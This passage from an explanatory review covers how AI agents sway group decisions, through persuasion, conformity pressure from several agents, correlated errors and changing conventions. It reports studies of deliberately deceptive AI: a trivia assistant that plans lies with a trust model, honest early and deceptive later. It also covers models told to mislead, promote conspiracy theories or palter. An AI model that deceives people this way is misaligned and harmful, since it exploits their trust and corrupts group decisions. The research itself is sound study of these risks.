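The fully informed Alex more than doubled the share of correct decisions, from about chance to over two thirds. Members of these teams also mentioned twice as many unshared facts as members of teams without an AI, and their success no longer depended on whether someone had favoured Gamma beforehand. However, this Alex recommended Gamma, so a team could succeed by following its recommendation. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better discussion rather than deference. Nine of the 28 teams still chose someone else, although they could have asked Alex for all the evidence.

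The partly informed Alex recommended one of the weaker candidates, which was the reasonable choice given the facts on its own sheet. Most teams rightly rejected this advice, but they also needed the facts on Alex's sheet, which nobody else had seen. They asked for those facts and discussed them at least as much as their own, but rarely combined them all. Eight of these teams chose Gamma, and in each of the eight at least one member had preferred Gamma from the start, much as in Stasser and Titus's experiment.

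Zercher and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of social validation, which means confirmation by another member. When Alex was fully informed, at least one teammate had also read each fact it shared. When Alex was the only one with a fact, nobody could confirm it, and the recordings show that such facts often surprised the teams. *AI as a Team Member*, the University of Mannheim's summary of the study, draws the general rule that people trust information from an AI only if they can check it against their own knowledge.

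The experiment doesn't establish such a firm rule. The two versions of Alex also differed in the quality of their recommendations, the partly informed teams had one person fewer, and the gap in trust was only about a quarter of a point. Still, the explanation points to a real difficulty, which is that the rest of the group can't tell a true fact that only the agent knows from one it has made up. A group that ignores whatever its members can't confirm will keep out some errors but also lose the facts it most needs. People in this experiment could check the agent's claims only against their own memories. On a real panel, an agent could cite the page where it found a fact, so that members could verify it even if none of them had known it.

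### Deliberate deception

A deceptive agent can also make false statements, but unlike an agent that makes honest errors, it can choose when to make them. It can be accurate while the group is forming an opinion of it, and lie later. Members can still check individual statements, but the agent's good record gives them less reason to do so.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025, *Learning to Lie*) tested such an agent on 25 teams of three university students. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the AI, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. Suppose each student gives 40 per cent of their points to the AI and 20 per cent to each person. If two students and the AI are right, the team earns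 80 per cent of the maximum. If the same two students are right but the AI is wrong, the team earns 40 per cent.

In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time and didn't try to mislead anyone. In the other 15 rounds, it sometimes lied without the students' knowledge. A planning program decided whether the AI should tell the truth by comparing the damage a lie would do with the trust the AI would lose. This required a model of how people's trust changes.

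One version of the AI used a formula adapted from Guo and Yang (2021), who had modelled one person's trust in one machine:

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

The Beta distribution describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. n_s and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and w_s and w_f are the weights a person gives to each. Mean trust is the first parameter in the brackets divided by the sum of both. With no record, the distribution is Beta(1, 1) and mean trust is 0.50.

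Suppose a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of 2. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, the distribution is Beta(9, 5), and mean trust is 9/14, or about 0.64. Two more wrong answers make it Beta(9, 9), which lowers mean trust to 0.50. The person now trusts the AI no more than they would trust a stranger, even though two-thirds of its answers have been right. Seven more right answers would bring trust back to 0.64.

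The drop is smaller when the record is longer. After 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, mean trust is 0.66, and two more wrong answers lower it by only 0.02. A group that judges an agent by its whole history will therefore be slow to notice when the agent's behaviour changes. To apply the formula to a team, Musaffar and colleagues allowed for people reacting differently to humans and to the AI, and scaled each student's trust in the four players so that the values added up to 1. The scaled values are influence weights like those in the DeGroot model, except that they change with each player's record.

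The other version of the AI replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on how students had allocated their points. Teams scored less per round, on average, once either version began to lie. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural network (p < 0.01), meaning that a drop this large would be very unlikely if the lies had no effect. It was not significant for the 12 teams that faced the formula (p = 0.12). These tests compared later rounds with earlier ones, and every team's AI eventually lied, so tiredness or harder questions might explain part of the drop. The neural network did significantly more harm than the formula (p < 0.05), and tiredness or harder questions are less likely to explain that difference.

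The formula is better as an illustration than as a prediction, because it predicted the students' allocations less accurately than assuming that everyone splits their points equally. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in their published abstract that the formula doesn't lag "too far behind" the neural network.

The students learned to distrust the AI and gave its answers fewer points as it got more of them wrong. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that they adjusted too late, after the AI had done significant harm. The students also failed to shift their trust towards the team's best player or away from its worst. Language models that allocated points from the same records also lost points because of the AI's lies.

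These teams saw the correct answer after every round, which few real committees do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5 about reasoning questions, and saw the right answer after each one. In the last conversation, the AI always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95 per cent of students if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61 per cent if it had been wrong in all four. Students felt unsure about the last question, so the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Even so, the AI could still persuade students who had seen it make four errors in a row.

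Without feedback, people didn't learn to discount the bad adviser at all. Jones and colleagues report overall persuasion rates of 48 per cent for an AI that had always been wrong and 38 per cent for one that had always been right. With feedback, the rates were 21 and 67 per cent. A hiring panel's situation is closer to the one without feedback, since the panel may learn only a year later whether it chose well, and never learns how the rejected applicant would have done.

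Students who noticed that the AI was unreliable still couldn't tell why. Those with the consistently wrong AI rated the possibility that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the possibility that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. The second explanation was correct. The cause matters because a group can correct a single error and keep using the agent, but if the agent is deceptive, the group also has to reconsider everything it has accepted from it.

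### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An operator who makes an agent more persuasive can unintentionally make it less truthful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' instructions and training, measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. They rated 81 per cent as accurate, but most methods that increased persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims.

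| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing the reply that a trained scorer predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
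| Instruction to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods themselves didn't persuade people. A model told to fabricate information made more false claims than one given the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra one. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because a model that runs out of well-supported arguments turns to weaker ones.

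The number of claims an AI makes is itself a problem for a group. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent, or about 0.9 false claims. If three panel members split the 22.1 claims between them, each would still have about seven to look up during the meeting.

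Later work suggests that facts change opinions more than behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation increased the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. How much people learned was strongly associated with how far their attitudes moved, but not with whether they signed. A committee vote is also an action, so an accurate agent might still affect it by means other than information.

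### AI dialogue that corrects false beliefs

Relevant facts from an AI can also make beliefs more accurate. Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that talking to a language model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why. An AI that gave facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points. Neither halving the length of the AI's replies nor telling people that it would try to persuade them made a detectable difference. Only removing the evidence and reasoned arguments clearly weakened the effect, as one would expect from informational influence.

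Listeners can't always tell whether the facts an AI gives them are real. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, they used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference between the sizes of these effects wasn't statistically significant, and the ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. Arguing against a theory did have one advantage, which was that it moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when the AI argued for one.

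Correction worked well. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, then had each false claim rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the researchers knew which claims were false and corrected them immediately, whereas a group would first have to discover the deception.

Prevention also partly worked. When Costello and colleagues instructed ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for a conspiracy theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against one still lowered belief by 11.0. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Among newer models tested without this instruction, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory when asked, but GPT-5.2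 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Fact-checking may not catch what produced the remaining 4.6 points, because only 5.9 per cent of the claims behind them were clearly false. The AI could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. The panel would face the same problem with an agent that had read all three members' notes and mentioned only the facts in favour of B. Each claim would pass a fact-check, so only a member who knew the omitted facts could object.

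Whether a correction works also depends on what people think of its source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had reason to see the AI as politically biased found it less persuasive when it challenged their misconceptions (by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger treatment). They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. An agent that could correct a group's mistake may therefore fail because some members think it favors the other political side.

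People are not always willing to repeat what an AI has led them to believe. In the last of their experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, the share rose by less than 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. None of these increases was statistically significant, although all three models had clearly raised private belief. The posts were hypothetical, and people may speak more freely to a few colleagues than to the public. But if group members are similarly cautious, fewer false claims will reach the discussion. The claims they keep to themselves can still affect how they vote, because nobody has had a chance to correct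 them.

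## Pressure to agree when several AI agents share a view

The groups described so far each had a single AI, but a hiring panel could consult three agents that all recommend applicant A. Deutsch and Gerard expected a machine to have almost no normative influence. Venerina and colleagues' results with one AI are consistent with this, since people who had heard the AI seldom wrote down a different answer from the one they had said aloud. But a single human opponent barely swayed Asch's subjects either, whereas three did, so a fair test of machines' normative influence needs several machines.

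### Robots in place of Asch's accomplices

Researchers first ran this test with robots. Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, recreated Asch's study with robots as the accomplices and found no significant conformity to them. In Salomons (2018), people played a game with three small robots and, when given the chance, often changed their answers to match the robots'. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, attribute the difference in results to the set-up and the quality of the interaction. Brandstetter's robots did little except state their answers.

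In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found that children gave in to robots on Asch's task, while adults resisted robots but gave in to human accomplices. The study included 43 children aged 7 to 9, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. Vollmer told Science News reporter Bower that children may see a robot as a social character where adults see a machine. The adult result may not be general. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) cites two later papers reporting that robots can cause normative conformity, one of them titled *Adults still can't resist*.

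Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) review this work in *More Isn't Always Better* and conclude that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but follow robots more when they are unsure, for example when judging emotions. An adult comparing the lengths of lines doesn't need a robot's opinion and has little reason to fear its disapproval. When the question is hard, the robot's answer provides some evidence, and people may follow it without feeling any pressure.

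### From one agent to five

Agents built on language models give arguments, which makes the effect of their number harder to measure. Three agents usually make more points than one, and the extra points may persuade people. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, therefore wrote a fixed set of arguments. One agent presented all of them, or three or five agents took turns presenting them in the same order. They analysed answers from 93 people (94 by another count in the paper), all of whom knew they were talking to AI agents. Each person discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents agreed with the person on one question and disagreed on the other.

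When the agents disagreed with people, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away, a statistically significant difference. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with people, opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents and by 0.13 points with three.

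Participants also rated on a seven-point scale how obliged they felt to agree. The average rose from 3.13 with one agent to 3.83 with five on self-driving cars, and from 2.92 to 3.72 on video games. Ratings of informational influence didn't differ reliably. Participants' written comments show a similar pattern.

| What people wrote afterwards | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
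| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Changed their opinion at least somewhat, when the agents disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Found the arguments convincing, when the agents disagreed | 32% | 27% | 36% |

The arguments were about equally convincing whoever presented them, but more people felt pressure as the number of agents grew. These percentages are based on very few people (one, four and six reported pressure), but some of the comments strongly suggest that the pressure was real. One person compared the five agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

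Two other differences between the groups may have exaggerated the effect of the number of agents. In the larger groups, the agents praised one another's points and a host agent sometimes announced that the others all agreed, neither of which could happen with a lone agent. The five-agent group was also younger, averaging 32 years old compared with 38 for the one-agent group. Within the five-agent group, each additional year of age was associated with 0.035 points less pressure on the self-driving question. If that held for everyone, the age gap would explain about 0.23 of the 0.70-point difference in pressure.

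Song and colleagues suggest that five agents persuaded people less than three did because people felt that unanimous opposition from five threatened their freedom to choose. The study didn't measure this kind of resistance, which psychologists call reactance, and with about 30 people in each condition, the weaker result for five agents could be due to chance. Still, Sasaki and Inaba cite an earlier experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding persuaders who all lectured the listeners made them feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

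Social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané set out in 1981, describes how influence ought to grow with numbers. It holds that influence depends on how many sources there are, how strong each one is (in status, for example) and how close they are to the person. For sources that are alike, the part about numbers is

impact = s × Nᵗ

where N is the number of sources, s is the impact of one source alone, and t is an exponent below 1. Because t is below 1, each extra source adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, three agents have 1.7 times the impact of one, five have 2.2 times, and it takes nine to reach three times. The value of s matters just as much. If one colleague had four times the impact of one agent, it would take 16 agents to match that colleague.

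A modest rise in felt pressure between one and five agents is compatible with the formula, although t can't be calculated from the ratings because a rating scale has no true zero. Other results fit less well. Asch's subjects made almost four times as many errors against two opponents as against one, whereas an exponent below 1 predicts less than double. And if five agents do persuade less than three, the formula can't explain it, since Nᵗ always rises with N. It is better to treat the formula as a description of how much pressure people feel, and to ask separately whether they give in to it.

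Tsuchiya and Baba found no such rise in pressure. They had 260 people judge 50 profiles each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, people predicted whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and GPT-4o wrote up their reasons in ordinary language. Each adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent), while people were right 64 per cent of the time before any advice.

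With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task, but accuracy didn't differ significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. People's average ratings of whether the AI felt pushy or put pressure on them were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, with no significant differences between panel sizes. The only sign of lost independence was on the income task, where people with three advisers felt less in charge of their decisions than those with one or five.

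Tsuchiya and Baba's results may differ from those for Song's clique because their advisers filed separate reports and never spoke to one another, and nobody pointed out who was the odd one out. Human features alone don't seem to create pressure. When the researchers gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone and tested them with another 88 people, neither accuracy nor reliance on the advice changed significantly. A few people may have reacted differently, including one who said an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

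### What one dissenting agent changes

Asch's subjects made a quarter as many errors when they had an ally who answered correctly. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the advisers often disagreed without being scripted to, because the researchers had chosen models that were equally accurate overall but differed on individual cases. For cases where a person's first answer conflicted with that of most advisers, the figures below give the average share in which the person switched to the majority's answer.

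| Advisers for and against the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People switched much more often when the advisers were unanimous. This can be reasonable, because unanimity is evidence. Suppose that the advisers erred independently, that each was right 70 per cent of the time, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each adviser's support for an answer would then multiply the odds of that answer being right by 7/3. Advisers on opposite sides would cancel out, so only the majority's margin would matter. The majority would be right 70 per cent of the time with a margin of one, 93 per cent with a margin of three, and almost 99 per cent with a margin of five.

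A person who treated the panel purely as evidence of this kind would follow a 3–2 majority as readily as a single adviser, and a 4–1 majority as readily as three unanimous advisers. But on all three tasks, participants were less willing to follow a majority with the same margin when any adviser disagreed. In the reoffending task, three unanimous advisers persuaded 56 per cent and a 4–1 majority only 38 per cent. Dissent may have relieved the pressure to agree, as an ally did in Asch's experiments. The participants' caution may also have been reasonable, because advisers trained on the same data are likely to split on the cases that are hardest to predict, and a majority on a hard case deserves less trust than the calculation gives it. The comparison is only approximate because different people saw panels of different sizes.

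Unanimous advice swayed people more than split advice did, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90 per cent of the time when the advisers were unanimously right, and 46 per cent when they were split. People whose first answer was right kept it 21 per cent of the time when the advisers were unanimously wrong, and 60 per cent when they were split. However, confidence fell when three advisers split, and a 3–2 split among five left people no more accurate than before they read the advice.

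In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) controlled how many agents disagreed with each participant, and when. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each chatted with three GPT-4o agents about one factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one question of values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two supported the participant. The diffusion condition began the same way, but one supporter switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

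Opinions on questions of values moved by about 11 points whatever the agents did. The conditions differed only on factual claims. The next table shows the average changes implied by Lee and Lee's published statistical model. The first two columns show movement in either direction, and the last shows movement towards the opposing agents minus movement away from them.

| Agents opposing the person on a factual claim | Distance from first answer, round 2 | Distance from first answer, round 4 | Net movement towards the opponents, round 4 |
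|---|---|---|---|
| All three throughout | 29 | 39 | 16 |
| One throughout | 22 | 28 | 14 |
| One, then two, then three | 15 | 24 | 8 |

Three opponents unsettled people the most, but they shifted opinions towards their view hardly more than a single opponent outnumbered by the person's supporters. The differences in net movement were not statistically significant. Many people facing three opponents went back and forth, and 17 per cent gave answers more extreme than their first after every round. Some of them suspected a set-up. One said the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted", and others complained that the agents kept repeating themselves.

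The results in the table are also noisy. The people in the last two rows were treated identically up to round 2, so the 7-point gap between them at that stage must be due to chance. The group facing three opponents was further from its first answers than either of them, so there is probably a real effect, but its size is uncertain. There was also no group without opposition, and someone who had guessed about koalas might have reconsidered after four rounds of discussion anyway.

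Lee and Lee argue that a lone dissenter can prompt deeper reflection than a majority, and some participants said the dissenting agent had made them check their reasoning. Participants also rated the agents in the minority condition as more trustworthy than those in the majority condition, but this supports the argument less than it first appears to, because the researchers averaged the ratings of all three agents, two of which had taken the participant's side.

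Watching agents change sides had mixed effects. One participant said, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Others found the sudden reversals confusing. By the last round of the factual task, people in the diffusion condition, where agents joined the minority, had gained 0.77 standard deviations more confidence than people facing one steady dissenter, even though the agents had switched on a preset schedule and not because of new evidence.

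Sasaki and Inaba tried to persuade people by having an AI agent change sides. In their study, 480 people discussed healthy eating with an agent that urged them to eat more regular or better balanced meals. A quarter of them talked to this persuader alone. The rest were joined by a second agent, "Yuu", which played a fellow listener and raised doubts for the first two turns. In two of the three groups with Yuu, it was persuaded in the third turn, while in the other it stayed sceptical to the end. Some people also had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

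Attitudes shifted most among people who chatted with Yuu and then saw the persuader convince it. On a five-point scale, they moved 0.63 points further than people who chatted with a Yuu that stayed sceptical, and 0.43 points further than people who saw Yuu convinced without chatting with it first. Both differences were significant. The reported differences imply that, compared with the persuader alone, a convinced Yuu increased the shift by 0.27 points when people had chatted with it and reduced it by 0.16 points when they had not, but neither effect was significant. The sceptical Yuu reduced the shift by a significant 0.36 points, so the clearest finding is that one unconvinced agent can weaken another agent's persuasion.

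People's acceptance of the advice jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave in. The timing suggests that they conformed at that moment, but they rated their own messages only after the conversation, when they knew how it had gone. Part of the jump was also a recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had kept their acceptance below that of people who talked only to the persuader.

### Pressure or evidence

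Someone who follows five agents more readily than one may feel pressure, or may think that five opinions are better evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) points out that behavioural economists have found people following others in ways that match rational updating on evidence. Song and colleagues conclude that their agents exerted normative but not informational influence, although the survey questions behind this conclusion can't fully separate the two.

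The normative questions are reasonable. One was "I felt like I had to agree with the agent(s)' opinion", and the other asked whether people had accepted the agents' opinion without being persuaded, which is close to the definition of compliance. The informational questions are less suitable. One asked whether the agents had persuaded people, and the other was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which someone who had given in to pressure could truthfully endorse. Neither asks whether a claim seemed more likely to be true because five agents made it, so a flat score doesn't show that people ignored the number of agents as evidence.

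Feeling pressure to agree is also different from yielding to it. In Song's experiment, the five-agent group felt the most pressure relative to people with one agent, but showed no significant shift in opinion. People with three opposing agents shifted half a point towards the agents' view. This shift is hard to explain as politeness to the agents, because people gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversations had ended. They had either come to believe what they reported, at least for the moment, or were trying to look consistent to the researchers.

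Tsuchiya and Baba tried to separate normative from informational influence by checking which people switched most. More switching among people who felt pressured would suggest normative influence, and more switching among people who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves would suggest informational influence. Switching correlated with felt pressure among people with five advisers on the reoffending task (a correlation of 0.42). It correlated with perceived intelligence among people with three advisers on the same task and in one of the income panels, though the paper's text and table disagree about which one. The researchers take this as a sign of both influences, but only three of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. People may also have rated the AI as intelligent because they noticed themselves following it.

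After each task, Lee and Lee asked people to rate how far they had answered against their true belief because of social pressure (compliance) and how far their belief had really changed (conversion). Compliance averaged 2.2 and conversion 4.6. Neither differed by condition, so people facing three opponents didn't report giving in more than people facing one. They reported slightly more compliance on factual claims than on questions of values, though one would expect the opposite if pressure were strongest where there is no right answer. People may not notice or admit that they have given in, so these ratings can't settle whether they did.

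In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, Zhong (2024) directly compared human and AI teams. Humans and AI exerted comparable informational influence, but normative influence was stronger in human teams. This agrees with Venerina and colleagues' comparison of spoken and written answers. In a second study, Zhong varied the accuracy of the information and found that people considered both this accuracy and the number of opinions. Weighing both could overload them and lead to worse decisions.

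Other experiments in the thesis suggest that a machine could exert real pressure if it had power over people. Giving a human or AI adviser a title that implied authority had no significant effect on decisions. But participants did change their decisions, often for the worse, when an authority figure could decide whether to punish them, and human and AI authority figures had similar effects. People may therefore respond to an agent's power over them even if they care little about its opinion of them. An agent that scores each panel member's performance for the director would have that kind of power.

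Other people's presence could matter as much. According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), normative influence is more likely when others are watching, and may grow when people expect to keep dealing with one another. In the experiments by Song, Lee, Tsuchiya and Sasaki, each participant was the only human present and would not deal with the agents again. On a hiring panel, a member who contradicts three agents does so in front of colleagues who may already have sided with them. If the agents attend every meeting, their shared position may also become a convention that members hesitate to break. The experiments therefore probably understate the pressure in a group of several people and agents, at least where the people take the agents seriously.

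### How much evidence agreement provides

People who follow several agents because they treat agreement as evidence can still go wrong by counting each agent as a separate source. Five people who read the same newspaper article don't provide five confirmations of what it says. Song and colleagues note that it is very easy to set up many agents that use the same data source, and that the number of agents then has nothing to do with their accuracy.

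A formula from statistics makes this precise. Suppose that n agents each estimate some quantity, such as how many years applicant A will stay. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one agent's error reveals nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same error. The average of the n estimates has an error variance of

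σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent agents that would be just as accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent opinions. The other four agents together add about a fifth of an independent opinion to the first.

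| Number of agents | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.25 |

However many agents there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8. Two independent people of the same accuracy would therefore provide more evidence than a hundred such agents. In social impact theory, by contrast, impact keeps growing as agents are added, though by less each time. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred agents would have ten times the impact of one but provide only a quarter more evidence.

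The DeGroot model can be used to estimate the possible damage. Suppose a panel member puts A's chance of doing well at 0.3, then hears five agents say 0.9. If the member treats each agent as a separate adviser with a weight of 0.1, the agents together get half the weight, and the member moves to 0.6. If the member instead treats them as 1.2 advisers, their total weight is 0.12, and the member moves only to about 0.37. Most of the shift to 0.6 therefore comes from counting the same opinion several times.

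The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so it applies only loosely to votes for A or B. It also assumes that the agents are equally accurate and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated. ρ measures how strongly the agents' errors are correlated, not how often they give the same answer. Five excellent agents will agree most of the time because they are right, so a panel can't tell from a single unanimous recommendation whether the agents are reliable or just tend to make the same errors. Estimating ρ requires many past cases with known outcomes, which hiring panels seldom have.

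How much weight agreement among agents deserves depends on how it came about. In Lee and Lee's experiment, the three agents ran on the same model and argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned. Song's agents followed a script. In both studies, the number of agents on a side was no evidence that the side was right, so anyone who found a claim more credible because three agents made it was mistaken, even if the arguments were sound. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were different models, and their disagreements were genuine, but all the advisers for a given task had learned from the same 500 cases.

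*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* reports that some participants wondered in their written comments whether the agents were independent or a coalition. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more credit to the dissenter. But people can only guess at independence from the way agents talk, and an operator can make copies of one model seem independent by giving them different names, tones and faces.

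A panel can lower the correlation among its agents' recommendations by giving the agents different material to read, such as one reference each. It can also collect their recommendations before they see one another's, because AI agents also conform to each other. Finally, it can ask each agent for its source. If all five recommend A because of the same sentence in the same reference, the panel has only one piece of evidence, which the finance officer can look up.

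## How AI members change a group's norms, with and without disclosure

An AI agent can change how a group works as well as what it decides. Suppose the members of a hiring panel usually describe each applicant in a short paragraph, but their new agent lists scores under five headings. The agent never argues for this format, but notes are easier to compare when they look alike, so the director starts adding scores and the others follow. By the tenth vacancy, nobody writes paragraphs. The panel now pays less attention to anything that doesn't fit under a heading, although no member proposed this.

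### How conventions form and change

The panel's new format is a convention, a shared way of doing something that is useful mainly because others do it too. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of a crowded pavement, where it matters little which side people walk on as long as they all choose the same one. Norms are similar, but groups often punish people who break them, and the threat of punishment is a form of normative influence. With a pure convention, people mostly want to match one another, and they treat what others did last time as evidence of what those others will do next. Researchers often use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably, and the experiments below mainly concern conventions.

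Conventions can last a long time and then change quickly. For almost a century, Spanish writers preferred to spell their word for "only" as "sólo". In the 2010s they switched back to the older "solo". Ye and Zino suggest this may be because "solo" is easier to type on American keyboards.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, watched conventions form and then tried to overturn them. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired players saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents otherwise. Players saw only their partner's answer, and nobody asked them to agree as a group. Every group still settled on a single name, because typing the name that recent partners had used was the best way to earn money.

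The researchers' confederates then started typing a different name every time. They couldn't argue for it, because the game allowed players to type only names, and the other players couldn't tell which players were confederates. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the one that adopted the new name had just one more confederate than the one that didn't.

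A committed minority is a group of members who keep to one position whatever the others do. To explain how such a small group can change a convention, Centola and colleagues modelled each player as remembering the names their last dozen or so partners typed and typing the most common one. This rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the players' choices. A simplified calculation shows why the size of the minority matters so much. It gives the chance that most of a player's last 12 partners used the new name, if each partner independently has the same chance of using it.

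| Share of partners using the new name | Chance that at least 7 of the last 12 used it |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.07% |
| 25% | 1.4% |
| 35% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 39% |

A chance of 1.4 per cent is small, but players have many encounters, and each player who switches makes the new name more common for the rest. When the minority is smaller, converts are so rare that they usually meet users of the old name and switch back. In Centola and colleagues' full simulations of large groups, the tipping point, the minority share at which the new convention takes over, was about 24 per cent.

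In the DeGroot model, by contrast, a single member who never moves eventually wins everyone over. The results differ because opinions in that model can shift gradually, whereas a player has to type one name or the other. Someone who has seen the new name in three of the last 12 rounds will type the old name again.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent tipping point isn't universal. In their simulations, it rose to 40 per cent when players remembered 100 encounters, and fell below 10 per cent when the alternative was twice as rewarding as the old convention. An agent whose format saves everyone work may therefore need few allies. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated people who copied their neighbours, and found that a much smaller minority was enough when its members moved around the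 network. In populations of only AI agents, the necessary share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model, according to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

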